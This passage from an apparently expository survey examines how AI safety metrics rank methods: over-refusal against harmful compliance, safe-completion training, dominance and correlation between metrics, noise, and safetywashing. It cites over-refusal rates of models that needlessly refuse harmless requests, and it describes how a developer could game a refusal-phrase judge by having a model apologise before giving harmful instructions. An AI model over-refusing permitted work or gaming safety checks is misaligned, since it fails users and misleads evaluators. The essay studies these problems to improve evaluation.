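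| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Falcon3-7B | 9.47% | **0.00%** |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

DeepSeek-R1-7B refuses far fewer harmless requests than Llama-3-8B but complies with far more harmful ones. Qwen2.5-32B does better than Llama-3-8B on both rates. Airavata-7B does worse on both, so refusing a lot doesn't guarantee safety.

Which model appears more over-cautious also depends on the set of harmless requests. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of them and Teuken-7B, a European model, refused 4.6%. On XSTest, Airavata-7B refused only 1.6% and Teuken-7B refused 11.1%.

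Al Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation between a model's over-refusal and its harmful compliance, and conclude that the first is almost no help in predicting the second. Cui and colleagues, however, had earlier found a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which suggested that in most models, greater safety comes with more over-refusal.

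The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Cui and colleagues compare two refusal rates, and a model that refuses readily will score high on both. Al Hasan and Biswas count only answers with harmful content as failures, so a harmless answer to a harmful request doesn't count against a model. Their correlation also depends heavily on Airavata-7B. Removing that model changes the correlation in their published OR-Bench figures from −0.03 to about −0.40, meaning models with more over-refusal tended to have less harmful compliance. Twenty models are too few to be confident about a correlation of that size, but the result is a reason to doubt that over-refusal and harmful compliance are unrelated.

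### A training method that wins until over-refusal counts

The clearest reversal in how methods rank comes from a study of the harmless examples used in safety training. Developers usually mix these with harmful requests so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that general-purpose examples work poorly for this purpose. A model that learns to refuse a request for help with a fake testimonial video may also learn to refuse harmless requests that mention making a video.

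Their alternative is to take each harmful training request, have GPT-4o remove the harm and keep the rest, and train the model to answer the result. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents becomes one about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 general ones from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. The table averages three sets of harmful requests and five sets of harmless ones:

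| Model and training | ASR, general | ASR, matched | Over-refusal, general | Over-refusal, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | **0.5%** | 4.4% | 89.6% | **28.5%** |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | **0.3%** | 3.2% | 67.5% | **28.5%** |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning to refuse mid-answer | **7.2%** | 12.0% | 57.3% | **22.2%** |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | **2.8%** | 13.3% | 34.9% | **16.2%** |

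(These are new averages of the paper's individual results, because its own combined scores don't match those results in the last two rows.)

In every comparison, training with general examples leads to a lower attack success rate but more over-refusal than training with matched examples. In the first row, the model trained with general examples refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 1% for the model trained with matched examples. If a paper reported only attack success, the model trained with general examples would appear better.

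Both rates come from searching for stock refusal phrases, which produces some errors. The average over-refusal rate also depends on which sets of harmless requests it includes. For instance, the gap on maths problems disappears with reinforcement learning because neither version refused any of them.

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, report a smaller reversal. They compared ordinary safety fine-tuning with training on answers written in the voice of an honest and kind fictional character. On Qwen3-4B-Instruct, ordinary fine-tuning gave a lower average attack success rate (0.90% against 3.53%), but the model with character training fully answered more of XSTest's harmless requests (66.4% against 56.8%). On Gemma2-2B and Llama3.1-8B, character training was better on both measures.

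### The exchange rate hidden in an average

Xue and colleagues add the average rates of harmful answers and needless refusals to get one score, which ranks methods in the same order as averaging the two rates would. This gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight, which is a judgment about how harmful answers compare with needless refusals.

Suppose model P complies with 2% of harmful requests and refuses 40% of harmless ones, while model Q complies with 10% and refuses 2%. The average of the two rates is 21% for P and 6% for Q, so Q wins on this metric.

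To see what the average assumes, let h be the share of requests that are harmful, c the harmful compliance rate and r the over-refusal rate. Let w be how many times as bad a harmful answer is as a needless refusal. The average damage per request, measured in needless refusals, is

h × w × c + (1 − h) × r.

P does less damage than Q only if

w > (1 − h)/h × (0.40 − 0.02)/(0.10 − 0.02) = 4.75 × (1 − h)/h.

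| Share of requests that are harmful | P wins only if a harmful answer is more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.75 times as bad |
| 10% | 43 times as bad |
| 1% | 470 times as bad |

A plain average of the two rates ranks methods the same way as this formula when w = (1 − h)/h. If half of all requests are harmful, a plain average gives a harmful answer the same weight as a needless refusal. If 1% are harmful, it gives a harmful answer 99 times as much weight. Either weight could suit some product, but people who average the rates seldom say which one they intend.

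Of the models that Fu and colleagues tested, the original model without the extra safety training oddly has the lowest average error, at 14.8%, compared with 18.2% for STAR-1 and 20.6% for SafePATH. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, STAR-1 does better than the original if a harmful answer is more than about 1.25 times as bad as a needless refusal, and most people would surely consider it worse than that.

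The same calculation can compare general and matched training examples. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common, general examples are better with ordinary fine-tuning (the first row of that table) only if a harmful answer is at least about 16 times as bad as a needless refusal. With reinforcement learning (the last row), the threshold is about 1.8 times. The case for matched examples is therefore much stronger with ordinary fine-tuning. If only 1% of requests are harmful, the thresholds rise to about 1,550 and 176 times.

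These large numbers need some caution because they assume that models refuse all harmless requests as often as they refuse deliberately tricky ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests but 0.6% of a set of prompts based on Wikipedia. If P and Q refused ordinary harmless requests a tenth as often as those in the test, P's threshold at 1% would be 47 rather than 470. To get a realistic exchange rate, a developer has to measure over-refusal on the requests real users send.

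A single value of w is also too crude, because an answer that helps someone build a weapon may be millions of times as bad as a needless refusal, while a tasteless joke may be no worse than a needless refusal.

### Judging the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI changed both its training and its measurements in this direction in 2025. It had trained its earlier models to either comply or refuse based on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a fireworks compound. OpenAI's o3 model gave full instructions when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

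Safe-completion training rewards the model for the answer it gives. One grader scores the answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for none, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is

reward = h × s.

A bare refusal is safe but scores low because it isn't helpful. An answer with dangerous instructions scores zero, however helpful it is. The model can score well on a risky request by staying general, or by explaining its refusal and suggesting something safer. But the formula still lets helpfulness make up for some lost safety, so a very helpful answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.8) scores higher than a perfectly safe but less helpful one (h = 0.7, s = 1).

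In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues tested two models that differed only in their safety training, one taught to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. The second comparison is closer to real use but less informative about the training, since the two models differ in many other ways.

Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. A language model classified each request as harmless, malicious or dual-use, meaning it could serve either purpose. It judged each answer safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. It separately graded the harm in unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on its severity and likelihood.

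In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

The unsafe answers also became milder in both comparisons. On 620 requests related to biological threats, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This share can fall because a model adds mild failures, even if it removes no serious ones. But Yuan and colleagues repeated the analysis over all answers to the 9,000 general requests and found the same shift away from serious harm.

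Grading severity matters most where the two measures conflict. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe answers than the refusal-trained model to malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the extra ones are probably less severe. If so, safe completion may do less total harm even though refusal training produces fewer violations. For example, 10 answers with a severity of 3 do more harm than 15 with a severity of 1, but a harmful compliance rate would rank the model that gave the 10 as safer.

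The helpfulness results are partly a product of how the scale scores refusals. A bare refusal gets 1, the lowest score, a refusal that teaches the user about safety gets 2, and one that offers useful alternatives can get 3. Safe-completion training rewards these same additions. XSTest would count all three as full refusals, because it measures only whether the model answered the question. OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity, so a response can now count as safe when it gives general information that models would once have refused to give. This may explain some of the safety gain.

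A test with human reviewers avoids the last problem because the reviewers didn't see the policy. For 2,000 requests about illegal activity, three to five reviewers compared the answers from each pair of models without knowing which model wrote which answer. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also had a third fewer answers with the worst safety rating.

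### Are partial answers too hard to grade?

The main objection to this approach is that judging the harm in a partial answer is more subjective than recognising a refusal. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less on harmful compliance (0.356). They disagreed mostly on answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a warning followed by compliance. Safe-completion training encourages some answers of this kind, so it may make such disagreements more common.

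A hand check doesn't settle which judge was better. One of the researchers reviewed 50 disagreements between the judges and reports siding with one in 47 cases and the other in 41. These figures can't both be right, because the researcher could side with only one judge in each case.

Yuan and colleagues use the human reviews to check their automated graders, though they concede that reviewers without a policy are more subjective. The reviewers and graders both favour safe completions overall, but this agreement doesn't show that either can tell when an answer about biology includes a single unsafe detail.

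A severity scale can reduce some of the disagreement between judges. If two judges disagree about whether a borderline answer violates the policy, a pass-or-fail metric records a complete disagreement, while a four-level scale may record a difference of one level. The scale helps less when they disagree about whether the information in the answer would work, because one judge could then rate the harm as negligible and the other as high.

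Refusals can also be useful while staying easy to recognise. *ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method that keeps refusing distinct from complying but steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. A judge can then check separately whether the model refused and whether the rest of the answer helped.

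## When metrics must agree, and when a change of winner is noise

Most of the metrics so far can change which method wins, but the choice arguably matters less than the examples suggest. If one method is better across the whole range of costs, a large family of metrics must rank it at least as high as the other. Many published changes of winner are also small enough to come from chance or tuning.

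### Better at every level of cost

Suppose method D behaves like method A in 50 of its 100 test episodes and has no violations or near misses in the other 50. D's cost is then 2 in the first 50 episodes and 0 in the rest, while A's is 2 in every episode. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer A.

The general condition is first-order stochastic dominance. Write X_D and X_A for the cost of an episode under each method. D dominates A if

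P(X_D > z) ≤ P(X_A > z) for every cost z,

which means that D is never more likely than A to exceed any given cost. Equivalently, if we sort each method's episodes from cheapest to most expensive, every episode of D costs no more than the episode of A in the same position.

The sorted version shows why the metrics have to agree. If a rule h turns cost into harm and never gives a higher cost less harm, each of D's sorted episodes does no more harm than its counterpart in A, so D's average harm can't be higher than A's. *Beyond Expectations* (2024) gives the same result for benefits instead of harms. The mean uses h(x) = x, and a count of episodes over some limit uses an h that is 1 above the limit and 0 below it. The survival score fits too, with h(x) = 1 − exp(−λx), whatever the shape of the violation-depth profile. Value at risk (VaR) and CVaR are calculated directly from the sorted costs,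 so D can't do worse than A on those either.

However, A and D tie on largest cost and on CVaR over the worst 5%, because metrics that cover only the tail leave out D's 50 clean episodes.

Waymo's record comes close to this pattern, since its crash rate was below the human benchmark at every severity level. Similarly, in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used eight methods to train a small language model to be safer. One was Safe RLHF, an existing method that limits the mean cost of the model's answers. The other seven compared the whole distribution of costs with that of the original model, each giving different weights to mild and severe answers. All eight trained models had a lower mean cost than the original, and each of the seven also did better than the original on its own weighted measure. Between 88% and 97% of their answers were safe, compared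 with 55% for the original. With a gap that large, the choice of metric hardly affects whether the trained models appear safer than the original.

The choice of metric matters more among the trained models. Safe RLHF had a lower mean cost than the version trained on CVaR, but the CVaR version had a lower CVaR. Both gaps were more than four times the standard deviation across three seeds, so this reversal is probably real.

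Exact dominance seems to be uncommon. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) applied it to a set of classification algorithms and could order only two pairs, with no clear best or worst algorithm. Dominance is also hard to establish from data, since 100 test episodes can easily miss a rare but very high cost.

### The weaker order for risk-averse measures

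D and B both have a mean cost of 1, but neither dominates the other. B has a violation in fewer episodes, 5 compared with D's 50, but its cost reaches 20, while D's never exceeds 2.

A weaker condition does separate them. It requires only that

CVaRₛ(D) ≤ CVaRₛ(B) for every share s.

D's CVaR is 2 when the share s is at most one half, and 1/s above that. B's is 20 when s is at most 5%, and 1/s above that. D is therefore better for any share below one half, and the two are equal from one half up. When outcomes are gains instead of costs, this relation is called second-order stochastic dominance.

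The condition covers every spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of the sorted costs,

ρ(X) = ∫ Q(q) w(q) dq,

where Q(q) is the cost that a share q of episodes doesn't exceed, and the weight w(q) never falls as q rises. CVaR is the case where the weight is zero up to some point and constant after it. Stacking such steps on top of one another produces any weight that never falls, so if CVaR never favours B at any share, no spectral measure can.

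A count of violations falls outside this family because its harm rises from 0 to 1 at the first unsafe step and stays at 1, however bad the violation gets. B can therefore beat D on violations while losing or tying on every risk-averse measure.

Among A, B, C and D, first-order dominance ranks only one of the six pairs, placing D above A. The weaker order ranks every pair except A and B. No risk-averse measure can rank another method above D, or C above any other method. For someone who has decided to be risk-averse, the choice of metric therefore matters much less than the earlier tables suggest.

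*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) prefers second-order dominance for qualities such as toxicity, on the grounds that first-order dominance doesn't assess the bad tail. Strictly speaking, first-order dominance implies second-order dominance, so a method that meets it also has the better tail. The objection makes more sense for the relaxed tests that researchers use in practice, which tolerate small exceptions that could all be in the tail.

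Neither result covers near misses or recovery time, because both concern only the total cost of an episode. A near miss adds nothing to that total, so two methods could have identical costs and very different numbers of near misses. Recovery time depends on the order of the steps. A policy with one run of 10 unsafe steps in every episode dominates a policy with 12 isolated ones, yet its longest unsafe run is ten times as long. Both results also assume a fixed definition of cost. If someone weights speeding by the excess speed instead of counting steps over the limit, the costs change and the methods must be compared again.

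### How closely do real safety metrics agree?

Where dominance doesn't settle the matter, a rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. Kendall's version, τ, looks at every pair of methods. A pair is concordant if both metrics put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. With n methods there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

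It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The four invented methods have these scores:

| Method | Episodes with a violation | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | **2** |
| B | 5 | **1** | 20 |
| C | **1** | 3 | 60 |
| D | 50 | **1** | **2** |

Between mean cost and CVaR, three pairs are concordant (A and C, B and C, C and D) and one is discordant (A and B). B and D tie on the mean, and A and D tie on CVaR, so τ = (3 − 1)/6 = 0.33. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also describes a version that corrects for ties by dividing by √((6 − 1)(6 − 1)) = 5 instead of 6, which gives 0.40. Violations and CVaR rank the methods in almost opposite orders, with five discordant pairs and one tie, so τ is −0.83, or −0.91 with the correction.

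A rank correlation can be a poor guide to which method wins. If two metrics rank ten methods the same way except for swapping the top two, Kendall's τ is still 0.96. In Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of five methods on PointGoal1, mean cost and CVaR ordered seven of the ten pairs the same way, for a τ of 0.4, but the method that won on mean cost came fourth on CVaR.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest published comparison for AI agents. It compares the same 18 language models on three tests. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, InjecAgent tests whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the output of its tools, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks when asked. The median Spearman correlation between the tests, which is calculated from ranks and also runs from −1 to 1, was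 only 0.22. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 on AgentHarm but the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, correctly clearing 4% of them.

Lack of skill probably explains part of that contrast. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The tests also measure different behaviour, so this isn't strictly a rank reversal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model can reliably refuse a user's harmful request and still obey an instruction hidden in a web page.

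Tests of similar behaviour agree much better. AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of harmful requests under attack, after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, though the interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97). The average correlation was 0.89 in the earlier experiment that changed only the wording of a judge's instructions.

Wang and colleagues also found a disagreement that comes entirely from the formula. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, and if a share π of the records is unsafe, its score is

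F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π at 52.7%, that is 0.69. This is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, all of which can tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, no better than guessing. More data wouldn't remove this reversal.

### Reversals that come from chance

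A correlation between two metrics can arise by chance from the choice of models. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between marking harmless records as safe on R-Judge and refusing harmful tasks on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

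Training adds more chance. CRAX's margins of error shrink as seeds are added, but they apply to one method's score, and the margin on the difference between two methods is larger. If their scores are independent and equally noisy, it is √2 times as large:

| Seeds per method | Margin on one score | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 127% |
| 3 | 40% | 57% |
| 5 | 22% | 31% |

With three seeds, a typical comparison can't separate two methods unless one scores more than 50% higher than the other. That threshold comes from averages over tasks, methods, rewards and costs, and individual tasks vary a lot. With ten seeds, Tomilin and colleagues report margins of about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the easiest version of Point Push, FOCOPS had a reward of 64.3 and P3O had 47.7. That 30% gap is within the margin on the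 difference, which would be about 42%.

Chance alone can also produce a change of winner between metrics. Suppose two methods are exactly equal on two metrics, and the errors in the two measured gaps follow a bell curve with correlation r. The probability that the metrics name different winners is

arccos(r) / π.

If two methods are truly tied on two metrics, the metrics will pick different winners 50% of the time when their errors are unrelated, and still 14% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.9. A study that compares many pairs of similar methods on several metrics is therefore likely to show some reversals from noise alone.

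A study shows a real reversal only if one method is clearly ahead on the first metric and the other is clearly ahead on the second. Few published cases meet that standard. For instance, the reversal between two driving planners on collision rate depended on a single clip.

One practical check is to resample the test data, recalculate every metric on each sample, and count how often the winner changes. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues did this in *Beyond Arrow* (2026) with a general knowledge test that also recorded how long the models took and how much they wrote. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. A robotics study would have to resample the training runs too, because resampling test episodes only measures chance variation in testing.

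### Settings and software

Changing a training setting can reorder methods more than changing the metric does. Tomilin and colleagues retrained four methods on the easiest version of Point Push with different settings, using three seeds and 300 million steps. The entropy bonus rewards a policy for varying its actions, and the clip limits how far it can move in one update. Each cell shows reward, with cost in brackets:

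| Method | Default | Entropy bonus raised from 0.005 to 0.02 | Clip lowered from 0.3 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | **50.3** (24.2) | 29.3 (24.8) | not used |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | **74.5** (25.7) | **82.1** (25.9) |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 69.7 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 70.1 (25.0) | 81.2 (24.9) |

FOCOPS has twice the reward of PPO-Lagrangian with the default settings, but less than half with the larger entropy bonus. Costs barely change, so no safety metric based on the final mean cost explains the reversal. Lowering the clip leaves two of the three other methods just over the cost limit of 25, so only PPO-Lagrangian would beat FOCOPS's default score under the usual rule.

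FOCOPS doesn't use the clip, but relaxing its own limit on policy updates raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2 in a separate set of longer runs. A fair comparison would tune every method with the same effort, and we don't know which would then win on this task.

P3O shows how large such differences can be. The developers of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, describe P3O as "relatively conservative", with lower costs and rewards than PPO-Lagrangian, but in CRAX, P3O had the most wins and the most violations during training.

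OmniSafe's own final results don't support the label very well either. In the tables of OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, P3O had a lower reward than PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of 14 tasks, but a higher mean cost on 11. P3O's mean cost was within the limit of 25 on four tasks, compared with eight for PPO-Lagrangian. Its lower reward therefore looks more like poor performance than caution.

Several differences could explain the disagreement:

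- OmniSafe trained for 10 million steps and CRAX for 500 million, on mostly different tasks.
- The weight of P3O's penalty stays fixed in OmniSafe's code. In CRAX it starts at 0.01 and grows or shrinks by about 10% at a time.
- The case study covers four tasks and judges P3O partly by how few of its training episodes went over the limit. It also leaves out points more than three standard deviations from the mean, which would remove some of the worst episodes.

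The last of these may be a real effect of the metric. On CarGoal1, P3O's final cost was 50.6 with a spread of 99.2, which suggests many low costs and a few very high ones. Like method C, a method with such results can look safe by its number of violations and unsafe by its mean cost. But nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Many tasks, one score

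Combining tasks into one score can also reverse the ranking, even if everyone agrees on the metric for each task. Suppose one method has costs of 10 and 200 on two tasks, and another has costs of 20 and 150. The second has the lower average, 85 against 105. Now divide each cost by that of an algorithm that ignores safety, say 40 on the first task and 1,000 on the second. The first method then wins, with an average of 0.225 against 0.325.

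Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, call averaging over tasks an unspoken utilitarian principle and suggest voting rules instead. Each task or metric casts a vote by ranking the methods, so its scale no longer matters. But voting has a well-known problem of its own. Take three metrics for methods A, B and C:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | B | A | C |
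| Episodes with a violation | C | B | A |
| Near misses without a violation | A | C | B |

A beats C on two of the three metrics, C beats B on two, and B beats A on two. The majority ranking is therefore circular and has no winner.

Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, shows that no clever rule avoids every such problem. With at least three methods and two metrics, no rule that turns every possible set of rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

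- If every metric ranks one method above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two methods depends only on how the metrics order those two.
- No single metric always decides.

CRAX's count of wins breaks the second condition, because a win depends on which other methods took part. P3O has eight wins and FOCOPS has six. Without CRPO and PPO-Sauté in the comparison, FOCOPS would have gained two of their wins on the robot arm task and P3O none, so the two would have tied at eight. Comparing P3O and FOCOPS directly avoids this problem, and P3O still leads. It did better in 12 of the 24 cases and FOCOPS in 9, and both were over the limit in the other 3.

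The theorem is less of a threat than it sounds, partly because it covers only rules that work from rankings. If every cost is in the same unit, such as dollars of damage, people can add up the costs instead, and the order of two methods then depends only on their own costs, not on which other methods took part. Agreeing on the unit is the hard part. The theorem also allows for every conceivable set of rankings, while real metrics tend to resemble one another. When Gordienko and colleagues searched for a circle among measures of accuracy, time and length, they found one in 51 of the test's 57 subjects. But across all the combinations of models and metrics they tried, the majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy, and 81% with one of accuracy and two of efficiency. Safety metrics that measure different things, such as attack success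 and over-refusal, are presumably closer to the 81% case.

### Reporting the whole profile

Researchers can also publish each metric separately instead of combining them. Readers can then apply their own weights and see when a method that is safe on average does badly in the worst cases. Only 12 of the 40 agent benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* report safety and usefulness separately. Another 24 measure only safety, so a model that refuses everything could do well on them.

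The drawback is that there may be no winner, and every developer can advertise the metric on which its own method comes first. A Pareto front narrows the choice a little by removing any method that another method matches or beats on every metric and clearly beats on at least one. In the table above, D eliminates A, but B, C and D all remain.

The Pareto front grows quickly as metrics are added. With ten methods and unrelated metrics, the front would contain an average of 2.9 methods with two metrics, 5.1 with three and 6.9 with four, so even four metrics would eliminate only about three of the ten methods. Noise adds to the problem, because a method can stay on the front due to a lead on one metric that would disappear with another seed.

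When the majority of metrics gives neither a consistent ranking nor a single winner, Gordienko and colleagues propose reporting the smallest group of methods in which every member beats every method outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection for machine learning, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. For all but one of the remaining 19, the methods could be narrowed to a shortlist. The choice within a shortlist depends on what the system is for, so a hospital and a games company may reasonably choose differently.

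## How a standard metric steers research

Few researchers choose a safety metric afresh for each paper. Most take the one that earlier papers used, and this may affect which methods people invent as well as which ones win. The argument has four premises:

1. A field settles on a default metric.
2. Researchers develop and publish methods that score well on it.
3. Methods that would do better on another metric get less work.
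4. The default metric differs from the harm that people care about.

If all four hold, the field ends up with worse methods than the same effort could have produced. If the metric matched the harm, steering would help, because everyone would be working on the right problem. If metrics didn't steer research, a bad one would only produce a wrong ranking of methods, which a better metric could correct later.

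### How 25 became the usual cost limit

The default cost limit in safe reinforcement learning, 25, comes from a 2019 paper by Ray and colleagues. Papers at the time used different tasks and evaluation procedures, and Ray and colleagues thought this made it hard to compare methods or to see which research directions were promising. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach, but they didn't propose a standard limit. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, supplies the costs and leaves the limit to whoever designs the system. In the paragraph that gives the size of their neural networks, they set the limit for their own experiments to 25 without giving a reason.

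In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reused these tasks and added many more. They compared versions of the main algorithms at a limit of 25 and expressed every cost as a multiple of that limit. In 2026, CRAX and CSPO both used 25 on every task in their main comparisons. CRAX can handle other kinds of constraint, but Tomilin and colleagues chose expected cost "due to its popularity" and listed their reliance on it as a limitation. Even Tetteh and Fleming, who object to judging safety by the average, compared the worst 10% of episodes with the same limit of 25.

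Ray and colleagues defended the cost rate at some length, but it was adopted less widely than the cost limit, which nobody had defended. The main results tables in *Safety-Gymnasium* give only final reward and cost, and CRAX and CSPO each measure violations during training in their own way. One likely reason for the difference is that changing the limit means retraining every competing method, whereas a new measure of training violations can be calculated from the training records.

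The default isn't universal. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which presents a method for hard constraints, sets the limit to 0 for every method and reports the probability that a policy is safe. (It has a cut-off of its own, because a method with a safety probability below 50% can't win on reward.)

### What red-teaming papers report

For language models, the nearest thing to a default is the attack success rate (ASR). Besides comparing eight judges, Wan and colleagues surveyed papers on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In June 2025 they searched the main conferences and libraries for papers that combined red teaming with a framework, taxonomy or guideline. They found 433 and kept 76:

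| What the paper does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reports an ASR | 66 | 87% |
| Reports harm scores | 21 | 28% |
| Measures usefulness | 3 | 4% |
| Adopts an earlier definition of harm | 23 | 30% |
| Leaves the definition to the judge | 18 | 24% |
| Develops its own definition | 5 | 7% |
| Gives no definition | 23 | 30% |

These papers report a metric with the same name but often measure it differently. About half used a trained classifier as the judge, nearly half used a language model, 18% searched for refusal phrases, and 17% used human judges. Some used more than one of these methods. In safe reinforcement learning, a cost of 25 on a given task at least means the same thing in different papers.

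The 4% share of papers that measure usefulness is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because someone who invents an attack has much less reason to check whether the model still answers harmless questions than someone who invents a safety training method. The survey also leaves out company reports, preprints and attack studies that don't call themselves red teaming. The low share of papers with their own definition isn't necessarily bad, since comparisons need shared definitions, but the 30% with no definition are harder to excuse.

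### Do researchers work towards the metric?

People who build benchmarks hope to steer research. Tomilin and colleagues call benchmarks a catalyst for research. They credit ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with motivating convolutional neural networks, and a set of Atari games with helping the development of deep Q-networks. But both examples are success stories with no comparison group. Convolutional networks are also decades older than ImageNet, which gave researchers a competition to win with them but didn't prompt their invention.

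*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a clearer example, though only one. It collected training methods from 28 human researchers as a baseline. Its score combines several benchmarks and is zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. One researcher's proposal for making a model more honest avoids a common type of training, partly because that training has sometimes pushed behaviour in the wrong direction, which would reduce the score to zero. The proposal also trains the model harder if the first attempt has little effect, because a very small change could score zero too. The researcher might well have proposed a different method if the scoring formula had been different.

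Only evidence from many papers could show whether the cost limit of 25 affects which results get published. Researchers who study publication bias look for results that cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold, and they could check for costs that cluster just under 25. In the main comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, their own method, CSPO, stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-PID exceeded it by 1.4 or less on three. One paper can't establish a pattern, and a method designed to correct violations should finish under the limit more often even without publication bias.

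Over-refusal may be a natural experiment, because its benchmarks appeared at known dates. XSTest came out in 2023 and OR-Bench in 2024, and OpenAI described its safe-completion training in 2025. This order fits the idea that the benchmarks redirected research, but it is weak evidence, because users could see needless refusals for themselves and companies had a commercial reason to reduce them. To separate these causes, someone would have to count the papers on over-refusal before and after XSTest and compare the growth with that of a similar problem that had no benchmark.

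### Which methods get less work?

Researchers have worked more on expected cost than on the alternatives, and CRAX alone adds results for seven safe methods. Safety Gym's default may not have caused this imbalance. Averages are also easier to train on than tails, so researchers might have preferred them even without Safety Gym.

Researchers have studied other metrics too. WCSAC limits the tail of the cost distribution, Sauté aims never to exceed its cost budget, and SB-TRPO aims for zero cost. But if a paper reports only the metric its method targets, readers can't compare the method with earlier ones, and if it reports the default, the method may look worse than it is.

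Showing that the default metric held back a better method would require knowing what researchers would have produced under another metric, and nobody can rerun the past seven years of the field to find out.

### Goodhart's law and safetywashing

Common metrics often differ from the harm people care about, and according to Goodhart's law, the difference can grow once people aim at the metric. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control, and others later extended this to any measure that becomes a target.

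Part of the effect needs no change in anyone's behaviour. Suppose that the scores of a group of methods and their real safety both follow bell curves, with a correlation of r. If someone picks the method with the best score, then on average

real safety of the winner = r × score of the winner,

with both measured in standard deviations above the average method. The best of 150 methods will score about 2.65 standard deviations above average. If r is 0.5, its real safety is only about 1.3 above average. If r is 0.22, the median correlation that Wang and colleagues found between tests of AI agents, it is about 0.6. The metric exaggerates the winner's lead, but choosing by it still beats choosing at random.

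A metric does more damage when people adapt their methods to it, because r can then fall or even turn negative. If the judge is a list of refusal phrases, for example, a developer could get an ASR of zero by training the model to apologise before it gives harmful instructions.

A safety score can also improve for reasons unrelated to safety training. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined models' results on ordinary tests into one capability score and checked which safety benchmarks rose with it. Many did, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. Later work has tried to separate safety from capability. For example, Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge when they compared agent tests.

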